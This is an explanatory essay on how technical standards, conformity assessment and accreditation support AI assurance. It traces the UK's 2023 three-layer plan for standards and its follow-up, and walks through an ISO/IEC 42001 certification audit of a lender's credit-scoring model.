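# Technical standards as the basis of AI assurance: from general risk management to sector rules

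## How standards, audits, certificates and accreditation fit together

AI assurance, a term borrowed from accountancy, is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, can be trusted. Most people who depend on an AI system cannot inspect it, so they rely on an assessor who can, much as people rely on auditors to check company accounts. The assessor needs agreed criteria to assess the system against.

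Technical standards are the main candidate for the basis of AI assurance. A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements, methods or guidance from a standards body. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) argues that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". In 2023 the government had proposed using standards in three layers: general standards, standards for single issues such as bias, and standards for single sectors.

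### Who writes standards, and how

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) write their AI standards in a joint committee, SC 42. According to its parent committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 was created in 2017 and first met in April 2018. SC 42's voting members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for the United Kingdom and ANSI for the United States. Other organisations can join as liaisons, which lets them comment but not vote. ISO's list of liaisons includes the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation.

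IEEE, a professional association for engineers, is also on that list, but it writes its own standards too. Europe has a parallel committee, JTC 21, under the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC. SC 42 sends a representative to JTC 21 and has looked for projects the two could develop jointly.

These bodies adopt one another's standards. CEN approved the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 as a European standard without changing it. The Slovenian standards body SIST (2020) and BSI then each issued it as a national standard. "ISO/IEC 17000", "EN ISO/IEC 17000" and "BS EN ISO/IEC 17000" are therefore the same document.

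A draft becomes an international standard through a series of votes. Under the 2026 edition of the procedural rules of ISO/IEC, the steps run as follows:

1. Someone proposes a project. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote must approve it, and at least five of them (four in a small committee) must supply experts.
2. A working group writes the draft. Its members, as ISO explains, act as independent experts and not as national delegates.
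3. The committee's national members comment on the draft, for at least eight weeks a round, until the chair judges that they have reached consensus.
4. All national bodies vote on an enquiry draft over twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the text needs technical changes after that, the national bodies normally hold a final six-week vote with the same thresholds. Publication follows.

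"Consensus" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. It requires that there be no sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leadership decides whether an objection reaches that level. Objectors have a right to be heard but no veto. A published standard is therefore one that a large majority of national bodies could accept, which is useful but not the same as the best current technical opinion.

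Developing a standard also takes time. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of a year. SC 42 agreed in autumn 2022 to ballot a proposal for what became ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, and ISO and IEC published it in July 2025. A first edition can then stand for up to five years before the committee has to review it. A standard written around one generation of AI models would probably be out of date well before then.

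### Requirements, guidance and reports

The ISO/IEC (2021) drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, and "may" a permission. IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* gives "shall" the same force. An organisation can therefore disregard every "should" in a standard and still conform to it. However, Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warn that judges and contract partners may expect a firm to have known and followed relevant content even if it was formally non-binding.

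The drafting rules require every "shall" statement to be objectively verifiable, and they ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". By the same reasoning, "the system shall be fair" could not be a requirement. A committee would have to specify a measure and a value, or fall back on something an auditor can check, such as whether the organisation has written down and applied its own fairness criteria.

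ISO and IEC also publish documents that look like standards and carry less weight:

- **A Technical Specification** can contain requirements. Committees use it when the subject is still developing or when they cannot muster enough support for a full standard.
- **A Technical Report** is purely informative. It may contain no requirements, recommendations or permissions, and a simple majority of the committee's voting members is enough to publish it.

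A Technical Report sets no requirements, so no one can conform to it, though this is easy to overlook. The UK government's guide matches kinds of standard to the questions that arise in a bias audit, such as whether some bias is acceptable in a system about to go into use. The documents it offers for product and performance requirements include ISO/IEC TR 24027, where "TR" stands for Technical Report. An auditor may learn a good deal about bias from this report, but it sets no threshold for acceptable bias.

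### Which standards can lead to a certificate

Certification needs requirements and an object that either meets them or doesn't. The table sorts standards by what they govern. Its categories are based on the UK government's, but it separates process standards from management system standards and leaves out standards for data formats and interfaces.

| Kind of standard | What it settles | Example | Can it support a certificate? |
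| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | What terms mean | ISO/IEC 22989, AI concepts and terminology | No, there is nothing to fulfil |
| Measurement method | How to obtain a result | ISO/IEC 24029-2, formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks | Not alone: a result needs a threshold from somewhere else |
| Process | How to carry out a kind of work | ISO/IEC 5338, AI system life cycle processes | Yes, if it sets requirements and a certifier offers a scheme for it |
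| Management system | How an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, handles risk and corrects itself | ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Yes, for the organisation |
| Product performance | What the product has to achieve | A stability and strength test for a table | Yes, for the product |

The furniture example in the last row comes from the drafting rules, in which ISO and IEC tell committees to prefer a performance requirement (the table withstands a given load) over a design requirement (the table has four wooden legs). Committees should also usually leave out requirements on manufacturing and test the finished product instead. But a committee may not specify a product's reliability if it knows of no test that could verify the claim in a reasonably short time.

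Many properties that people want from AI systems have no such test, or only a disputed one. I expect committees to therefore favour requirements on organisations, which an auditor can check with interviews and records.

The rules separate product conformity from management system conformity. A product standard must not make conformity depend on meeting a quality management standard such as ISO 9001, so a good product from a badly run firm can pass. A well-run firm with a poor product can also conform to a management system standard, because such standards contain no product tests.

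### From the standard to the accreditation body

ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020) provides the vocabulary for what happens after a standard is published. It defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" and classifies assessors by their relation to what they assess.

- **First-party** assessment is the work of whoever provides the object, or is the object. A consultant who carries out an internal audit under the supplier's control still counts as first-party.
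- **Second-party** assessment is the work of someone with a user's interest in the object. Purchasers are the obvious case, but the definition also takes in consumer groups and regulators that protect consumers.
- **Third-party** assessment is the work of someone independent of the provider and with no user interest.

Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition doesn't cover payment, so a certifier paid by the supplier it audits can still be a third party. ISO and IEC treat impartiality, meaning freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, as a separate property.

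The standard sets the criteria, and an assessor then gathers evidence. This may be through a test, which determines a characteristic of the object by a set procedure, or an audit, which evaluates how far the object fulfils the requirements. Either way, the assessor usually examines only a sample of the material. The next steps are to review the evidence and decide whether it demonstrates that the object meets the requirements. If it does, someone issues a statement of conformity. In ISO/IEC 17000, this is a declaration if the supplier issues it about itself and certification if a third party issues it. The certifier can repeat its checks later, and can suspend or withdraw the statement if the object no longer meets the requirements.

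That leaves the question of why anyone should believe the certifier. Accreditation is the answer: a third party's formal statement that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities. The limit to particular activities matters, since a certifier with accreditation for one kind of audit has shown nothing about another. Three standards set the main criteria:

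- ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that audit and certify management systems.
- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17025 governs testing and calibration laboratories.

For AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, had twelve organisations applying to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 in 2025, in addition to a first group.

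National accreditation bodies rely on mutual recognition, with no higher authority above them. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes the single organisation that has managed the global arrangements since January 2026. The organisation replaced separate bodies for laboratories and for certifiers, and the principle is still "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

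An unaccredited body can issue a certificate, because certification by definition requires a third party but not an accredited one. Buyers therefore have to check whether the certifier is accredited, and for much of AI assurance no accreditation exists yet. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) considered this problem in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, DSIT weighed three options: certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting assurance firms. It began with the professionals because the market is too young for anyone to write general requirements for the firms, a reason quoted by Wiggin (2025), another law firm. A company that tests language models for bias, for example, may do excellent work, but its customers have no accreditation scheme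 designed for such firms to consult.

### One purchase, three claims

Suppose a retailer wants software to rank the CVs it receives. The salesperson claims that the supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, that an outside laboratory has tested the tool, and that the tool is lawful.

The certificate is about the supplier. If the certifier is accredited for this work, the retailer can reasonably believe that auditors found a working system for managing AI risk in the part of the business they examined. The retailer should read the certificate's scope, which might cover the supplier's payroll products and leave out the CV tool. Even if the scope includes the tool, the auditors did not have to check whether it ranks good candidates above bad ones.

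The test covers one version of the tool on one set of data. Suppose the laboratory ran 5,000 old applications to a bank through the software and reported how often it shortlisted men and women. If the laboratory is competent, those figures are good evidence about that version and those applicants. They may not hold for the retailer, because its applicants are different people applying for different jobs and the supplier may have updated the model since. The retailer also can't judge from the report whether the gap between men and women is acceptable unless someone has set a limit.

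Lawfulness depends on facts neither document covers, such as where the retailer operates, what it tells applicants, and whether a manager ever looks at the people the software rejects. The drafting rules forbid committees to put legal or statutory requirements into an ISO or IEC standard, so conformity to one cannot establish legality. ISO/IEC 17000 similarly warns that the assurance given by a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". A legislature can partly connect conformity to legality by giving a standard legal effect, as the EU does with harmonised standards. A supplier that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers, until someone shows otherwise.

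## The United Kingdom's 2023 proposal for three layers of AI standards

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, *AI regulation: a pro-innovation approach*, which proposed to govern AI without a new law. It set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators would apply these under their current powers. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would apply them to finance, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) to medical devices.

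Principles this broad give an assessor little to check. The government expected technical standards to supply the detail, and Box 4.1 of the white paper suggested the order in which regulators might introduce them.

### The three layers

Regulators would start with Layer 1, standards that apply to any use of AI. The government named three, on management systems, risk management and quality. It wanted regulators to start here for consistency. A software firm may sell to a bank, a hospital and a recruiter, and so deal with several regulators. If they all encourage the same management standard, the firm can set up one system for handling AI risk and show it to each of them.

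Layer 2 adds standards for single issues such as bias and transparency. A management system standard leaves an organisation to work out many of its own risks, and Layer 2 is meant to adapt that general practice to the risks AI raises in a particular context. Each standard would help firms act on one of the five principles. These standards apply across sectors, so regulators could add guidance for their own sectors.

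Layer 3 consists of sector-specific standards, which regulators could encourage "where relevant" to help firms meet specific legal requirements and performance measures. In the government's healthcare example, a supplier might apply general management standards, a cross-sector safety document and BS 30440, a British standard for healthcare AI, to the same product.

This order makes sense for regulators, who can agree on general standards more easily than on specific ones. It is less helpful to patients and job applicants, who want to know whether a particular system works, because Layer 1 provides the least information about that.

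### Encouragement without a legal duty

The white paper proposed no new legal requirements, and it worded every layer as something regulators "could" do. A regulator could encourage firms to adopt a suitable standard, for instance by citing it in guidance. Firms would be free to ignore the standard, although existing law such as the Equality Act 2010 would still bind them. Those that adopted the standard could hire an assessor to check their work against it. This check helps assurance because assessors who work from the same standard at least ask the same questions, so a buyer can compare their reports.

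The government illustrated this with scoring models. Some lenders use AI to score people who apply for credit, and some employers use it to score job candidates. The FCA could promote standards on bias in credit scoring, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) could do the same for hiring. A supplier that sold both kinds of model could then use one method to find and reduce bias.

However, the example also shows that Layer 2 offered little in 2023. The government named two documents on bias. ISO/IEC TR 24027 is the Technical Report that sets no threshold for acceptable bias, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 was then a newly approved project. A lender that followed the FCA's advice would have had to choose its own limit for the gap in approval rates between men and women.

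### What became of the ten standards

Box 4.1 refers to "available" standards, but its footnotes give a publication date for only two of the ten they list. ISO, IEC, IEEE and BSI have since published all ten.

| Layer | Standard | Subject | Stage given in March 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Enquiry draft | Published December 2023; also a European standard since 2026 |
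| 1 | ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risk | Final draft | Published 2023 |
| 1 | ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | Enquiry draft | Published 2023 |
| 2 | ISO/IEC 12792 | Taxonomy of transparency | New project | Published November 2025 |
| 2 | IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published 2021 | 2021 edition, which DSIT still cited in 2025 |
| 2 | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explainability | New project | Published 2025 |
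| 2 | ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | Published 2021 | Still a Technical Report |
| 2 | ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treatment of unwanted bias | New project | Published 2024 |
| 3 | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | None given | Published 2024 |
| 3 | BS 30440 | AI in healthcare | None given | Published 2023 |

The government listed ISO/IEC TR 5469 under Layer 3 even though it applies across sectors. BS 30440 is therefore the only sector standard the government named.

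Publication of these standards has helped assessors less than the table might suggest. ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 12792 as a taxonomy of the kinds of information people may need about an AI system. An assessor could use it to describe what a supplier's documents leave out, but it does not specify how much a supplier has to disclose. ISO/IEC 23894 offers only guidance, and the two Technical Reports offer less than that. The clearest candidates for assessors to check against are ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations, BS 30440 for healthcare products and IEEE 7001, which according to the white paper has "measurable, testable levels of transparency".

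ISO/IEC TS 12791 is also narrower than its place in the footnotes implies. Its full title, as Genorma's *Standards search* lists it, limits it to "classification and regression" tasks, in which a model sorts cases into categories or predicts a number. That covers credit scoring, but not obviously a chatbot that interviews candidates.

### From standards to assessors

DSIT issued the first follow-up, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), to regulators that February. It suggested that they identify standards that could help firms and cite these in their guidance. DSIT added that it was not asking regulators to prescribe any standard and did not endorse any itself.

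The guidance sorted standards by principle instead of by layer. It listed 17 standards, at least six of them still in development. It listed none for contestability and redress, the principle that matters most to someone who wants to challenge an AI system's decision to refuse them a loan. DSIT promised fuller guidance by summer 2024. A general election that July brought in a new government, and no second phase appears to have followed.

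The new government concentrated on the market for assessment. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance goods and services. They employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the cost of their inputs). Much of this is not independent assessment, since the total includes 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. Only 84 firms specialised in AI assurance, and they contributed £0.36 billion. Many suppliers also sell advice, training or software tools, so even a specialist may not have carried out any audits.

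In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, DSIT repeated the total of 524 but also gave a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without explaining how the two relate. In 2024 DSIT thought the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate, whereas the roadmap put the potential at over £18.8 billion if barriers to the wide adoption of AI come down. These forecasts imply growth of about 18% and 30% a year from 2024, respectively. Both estimate how much assurance firms might sell and don't measure the quality of the assurance.

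DSIT acknowledged that the quality of what these firms sell is unclear. No UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Because standards were still developing, it was unclear which ones AI systems and their assessors ought to meet. Box 4.1, published two and a half years earlier, was supposed to help settle that question.

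The roadmap considered three routes to better quality: certifying professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. DSIT judged the last two premature. Process certification, such as a quality mark for how a firm carries out bias audits, can be slow and expensive, which would shut out small firms. Assurance firms often combine several methods for each client, so a certificate for one method would cover only part of the job. Certification is also static, and DSIT worried about "inferring consensus where it does not exist". If experts still disagree about how to audit a model for bias, a quality mark for one approach could suggest that they agree on it and make it harder for a firm to switch to a better one later.

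DSIT's example supports this caution, perhaps unintentionally. DSIT suggested that someone might develop a certification against ISO/IEC 24027, the Technical Report on bias, which BSI uses in a service for testing algorithms. Because the document is a Technical Report, someone would first have to write requirements to certify against.

Accreditation also lacked standards. There were no general requirements for assurance firms, whose work varies widely, and few standards for accredited firms to certify against. The paper noted the UKAS pilot for ISO/IEC 42001 and suggested that accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible way to improve assurance firms in the near term.

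DSIT modelled its plans for the AI assurance profession on the UK Cyber Security Council and its framework for assessing people's competence in cybersecurity. Demand was growing, and BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals. Qualified staff would also help firms show customers that they were competent. But DSIT thought it was too early for a regulated industry body with a professional standard, so it began with a code of ethics and a description of the skills an assessor needs. Auditing would probably be the first specialism to get a certificate, because it is relatively mature.

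This nearly reverses the 2023 plan, which started from standards and expected assessors to use them. It is a reasonable response to the state of the standards, but even a skilled auditor needs criteria. Two excellent auditors could disagree about whether the same CV-ranking tool is fair because they chose different measures of fairness. All three routes are also ways of checking the assessor or the assessor's method. DSIT put the certification of AI products outside the roadmap's scope, so none of the routes would produce a statement that a particular AI system meets a particular requirement.

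The consortium that DSIT had promised began work in June 2026. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, BCS leads it, and the other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. Two independent experts sit with them. DSIT convened the group for an initial year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should deliver in that time:

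- a framework of skills and competencies;
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who sign up to it;
- requirements on what information assessors need from the firms they assess;
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting the UK's framework to those of other countries;
- recommendations on the longer-term route to a recognised profession.

The work on access to information could matter more than its place on the list suggests. DSIT found that firms often withhold training data and other material from assessors, citing commercial confidentiality. An auditor who sees only the paperwork can say little about the model. But the list does not include choosing the standards AI systems should meet or persuading regulators to back them.

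### Which regulators have acted

The proposal depended on regulators pointing firms to named standards, and there is little evidence that they have. The MHRA is the main exception, though its practice predates Box 4.1. The white paper reported that the MHRA regularly used standards to clarify legal requirements and designated some, so that manufacturers who met them were presumed to comply. Other regulators saw the potential of standards, but the government called their thinking "nascent".

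An annex to the 2024 guidance lists what regulators had published on AI, including documents from the EHRC, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Care Quality Commission and the Advertising Standards Authority. DSIT's summaries of these five describe existing legal duties and good practice, and mention no technical standard. The documents themselves may cite some, but standards were evidently not their main subject. The EHRC's entry is guidance for public bodies on their equality duty, whereas the white paper's idea was to promote bias standards to suppliers of recruitment software.

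Assurance practice is uneven across sectors. techUK, the trade association for UK technology companies, compared five sectors in *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025). Banks and other financial firms were comparatively advanced, mainly because they already had routines for checking their statistical models and a consolidated set of regulators. Police forces, courts and emergency services were adapting several frameworks at once, including ISO/IEC 42001. Schools had no consistent capacity to evaluate suppliers' claims. In these examples, assurance grew out of each sector's existing practices. ISO/IEC 42001 is the only Layer 1 standard mentioned, and there is no sign that a regulator had encouraged the organisations adapting it.

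Late in 2026, the industry was still asking for common expectations. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a techUK paper about services such as energy, water and transport, reported that delivery of the roadmap was well underway. It still called on regulators to publish shared expectations for AI assurance "that the market can build to". Layer 1 was meant to provide something very similar. techUK's members include companies that sell assurance, so it has a commercial interest in clear rules, but it would have had little reason to ask if regulators had already agreed on a set of standards.

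### Gaps in coverage and the speed of standards

Critics doubted the approach from the start. In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) called it light-touch and out of step with growing calls for robust regulation, and thought it particularly inadequate for the public sector. The difficulty for the standards in Box 4.1 is that a layer has no effect unless a regulator promotes it.

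The white paper gives the example of legal services in England and Wales, where regulators oversee only six kinds of work. An AI system that writes wills or contracts could therefore fall outside their oversight, even though many people would call this legal work. A regulator that tried to enforce the principles beyond its remit could be challenged in court. The government acknowledged a similar gap for large language models, which it thought unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit.

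Gaps can also arise within a regulated sector. DSIT's 2024 guidance accepted that some regulators may be able to place legal responsibility only on the company that uses an AI system, and have to rely on non-statutory measures for its developer. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model, for example, the FCA can question the bank, but the supplier has the evidence about how the model was trained and tested, and can decline to follow a voluntary standard. The bank's remedy is to insist on the standard in the contract, if it has enough bargaining power.

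The government argued that standards are flexible because committees can update them as technology and good practice change. Laws take longer to change, and a detailed AI statute from 2023 would probably have needed amending by now. A regulator can also cite a new edition of a standard in its guidance without waiting for Parliament.

First editions have not been noticeably quick, though. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) dates the start of work on that standard to August 2020 and its publication to December 2023, 40 months later. The EU's AI Act took 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. The transparency taxonomy was already an approved project in March 2023 and took at least another 32 months to appear. Until then, regulators who wanted to encourage its use had no finished standard to recommend. Revisions may be faster,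 but these AI standards are too new for anyone to know.

Revising standards faster would not resolve the complaint about coverage. Even if a committee revised a standard for automated will-writing every year, there might still be no regulator to recommend it.

A better reply is that customers can demand standards themselves. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors are asking for evidence of assurance before investing, that insurers take it into account, and that procurement teams have begun to write AI governance into contracts. This pressure could reach suppliers that no regulator covers, as well as the developer of the bank's credit model, which wants the sale.

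But customers have to know what to ask for. DSIT's 2024 research included a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Almost all had heard of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but far fewer had heard of bias audits (62%) or conformity assessments (61%). Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations.

Members of the public are in an even weaker position. In DSIT's focus groups, which had 35 participants, people deciding whether to trust a technology looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a certification mark. Many of them would probably assume that a company's ISO/IEC 42001 mark is a judgement of its products.

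## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard in Layer 1, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. Any organisation, from a sole trader to a government department, can apply it if it provides or uses AI products or services. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which has 12 pages of general requirements (clauses 4 to 10), four pages of controls and 25 pages of advice on the controls.

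Suppose a consumer lender wants a certificate. It has built a model that estimates each loan applicant's risk of default, and it rejects those whose estimated risk is too high. Thirty of its staff build, run or use the model.

### Clauses 4 to 10 as a cycle

ISO and IEC give their management system standards the same clause numbers and titles, so a lender that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 on information security can extend its existing management system to cover AI. The clauses form a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting, which Gierl (2026), in *ISO 42001*, calls the "Plan-Do-Check-Act logic" of such standards.

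Planning starts with clause 4, under which the lender decides which parts of its business the management system will cover and determines its role in relation to each AI system, such as producer, provider or customer. The role affects which duties make sense. A lender that trained its own model can answer for the training data, while one that bought a model has to ask the supplier. The lender also identifies who has a stake in its AI, such as applicants and regulators, and decides which of their requirements the management system will address. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning duties.

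Clause 6 contains the most substantial requirements. The lender sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then assesses the consequences of each risk for the company, for individuals and for society, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its criteria. It must also carry out an AI system impact assessment of how the model's use and foreseeable misuse could affect people, and consider the findings in its risk assessment. For example, the lender may lose a little interest by wrongly refusing a loan, but the applicant could be left without the car they need for work. The lender then chooses controls, and designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

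Clause 7 covers resources, competent staff and record-keeping. Clause 8 requires the lender to carry out its plans and to repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes. Retraining the model on data from a recession would probably count as a significant change. Clause 9 requires the lender to decide what to measure, run internal audits and have top management review the results.

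Clause 10 covers failures. If a software fault makes the model ignore applicants' second incomes, the lender must fix it, deal with the consequences, find the cause, look for similar faults elsewhere and later check that the fix worked. Dealing with the consequences could mean reconsidering everyone it wrongly turned down, but the standard leaves that decision to the lender.

These clauses require the lender to set its own limits, rather than meet a prescribed maximum error rate, and to keep records of what it did. An auditor can then compare the records with the limits.

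### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups. The last column of the table gives examples of evidence the lender might show an auditor.

| Group | Controls | What the organisation does | Evidence at the lender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policies | 3 | Documents an AI policy, fits it to other policies and reviews it | A policy that covers automated lending decisions |
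| Internal organisation | 2 | Allocates roles and gives people a way to report concerns | A named owner for the model and a confidential reporting line |
| Resources | 5 | Documents its data, tools, computing and staff | An inventory of credit data and training software |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assesses effects on individuals, groups and society | A study of what happens to people the model wrongly rejects |
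| Life cycle | 9 | Sets objectives, then specifies, designs, tests, deploys, monitors and logs the system | A test plan with conditions for release |
| Data | 5 | Manages the acquisition, quality, origin and preparation of data | Notes on how staff filled in missing incomes |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Informs users, accepts reports of harm and plans how to communicate incidents | Instructions for loan officers and a complaints channel |
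| Use | 3 | Sets rules and objectives for responsible use and keeps to the intended use | A check that nobody uses the score to price insurance |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Allocates responsibilities, checks suppliers and considers customers' needs | A contract with the credit bureau that sells it data |

Most of the controls require the organisation to define, document or assess something. A few go further, though the organisation still writes the requirements it must meet. One requires it to ensure that its data meet its data quality requirements, and another that the system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment.

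Annex B gives advice on each control, nearly all of it worded with "should" or "can". The organisation can adapt or replace this advice without having to justify doing so. For example, the control on testing requires the lender to define test measures and criteria for using them, but evaluating the system against its criteria is only a "should" in Annex B. A lender that skipped testing altogether would still have trouble meeting the control on deployment.

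Organisations do not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. The lender first decides how to treat each risk and which controls that requires. It then checks its list against Annex A to make sure it has not missed a necessary control, and adds its own if the annex is not enough. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. Acceptable reasons for excluding a control include that the risk assessment shows no need for it and that no outside rule requires it.

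The lender might include the control on data quality because errors in recorded income could lead to wrong refusals. It might exclude the control on suppliers because it built the model in-house. An auditor should challenge that exclusion, since the lender buys data from a credit bureau. Two certified lenders can have quite different controls, and a customer would find the differences in their statements of applicability.

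### Companion standards on risk, impact and quality

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment, an impact assessment and performance monitoring, but says little about how to do them well. Three companion standards help with this:

- **ISO/IEC 23894** is guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it in notes, which carry no requirements.
- **ISO/IEC 42005** is guidance on AI system impact assessment. It dates from 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, so the 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001 could not build on it.
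- **ISO/IEC 25059** is a quality model, which breaks the quality of an AI system into named characteristics. Annex B suggests using it to define performance criteria. It gives the lender a vocabulary for those criteria but no pass marks.

The lender could get its certificate without reading any of them. ISO/IEC 42001 incorporates only one other standard into its requirements, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines terms. However, under the rules for certifiers, an audit team is expected to know ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005, so both may influence the questions it asks.

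### ISO/IEC 42006: who may audit, and for how long

Certifiers of any management system must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, an April 2026 checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, lists clauses from both standards together.

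Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and, within the past five years, either ten audit days or three management system audits. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, bias, data quality and AI law. It must also know the client's field, so expertise in medical imaging would not be enough to audit the lender.

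The leaders of these teams should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so by 2025, so certifiers may count three information security audits instead until 2027.

An auditor with one year of AI work experience should be able to notice that a test report is missing, but may not notice that a lender tested its model only on people it had lent to. Such a test can't measure how often the model refuses good borrowers, because nobody knows whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

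ISO/IEC 42006 also governs how long the audit takes. A certifier has to calculate the time from an annex and may divide it among the team but not cut the total. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives figures that the firm, a certifier itself, attributes to the standard. These are the estimated auditor days for some of its size bands:

| People in AI roles | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
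| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

The lender has 30 people in AI roles and both produces and uses its model, so its audit would need 11.5 auditor days, or about six working days for a team of two. If it had bought the model and only used it, the estimate would be six auditor days. Audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. An organisation with 150 people in several AI roles, five times as many as the lender, would get only about 50% more time.

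ISO/IEC 42006 tightens the rules on conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already forbids certifiers to offer consultancy on management systems. The new standard specifies that they may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. They may not carry out a client's internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection". They can still teach generic public courses and visit a client beforehand to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready.

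These rules stop a certifier from assessing its own work. But the lender still chooses and pays the certifier, and can switch to another next time.

### One audit, from scope to certificate

The lender applies for a certificate that covers its credit model and has to disclose any consultants who helped it prepare. The certifier checks that its own staff are competent to do the audit and that the proposed scope includes all the significant processes and risks relevant to the model. It also asks whether the lender will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't audit the system adequately without that material, the audit has to wait until the lender and certifier agree on access.

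In stage 1 the auditors study the design of the system by reading the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability and the procedures for releasing a new version of the model. Linford & Company, a certifier, says in *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* that its auditors also confirm at this stage that the client has completed an internal audit and regular management reviews. The auditors write a report, and the certifier decides whether the lender is ready to continue.

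In Stage 2, the auditors check whether the lender follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, watch them work and sample records. Suppose the lender has released 24 versions of the model, and its procedure requires a test report, an updated impact assessment and a manager's signature for each. The auditors pull the files for six. In one, they find that the team added a new data source without updating the impact assessment. They also find that a loan officer has no training record.

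The sample could easily have missed the first problem. If two of the 24 files had the same defect, a random sample of six would miss both about 55% of the time (18/24 × 17/23). The rules therefore require the audit report to carry a disclaimer that the auditors examined only a sample.

The auditors record each failure as a nonconformity, citing the requirement and the evidence. They may not suggest a cause or a remedy, since they would then be checking their own advice at the next visit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 classes a nonconformity as major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor otherwise. The missing training record is probably minor, so the certifier only has to accept the lender's plan to correct it. The auditors might class the outdated impact assessment as major, because the lender's release procedure allowed the change. In that case, the certifier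 must verify the correction before issuing a certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage.

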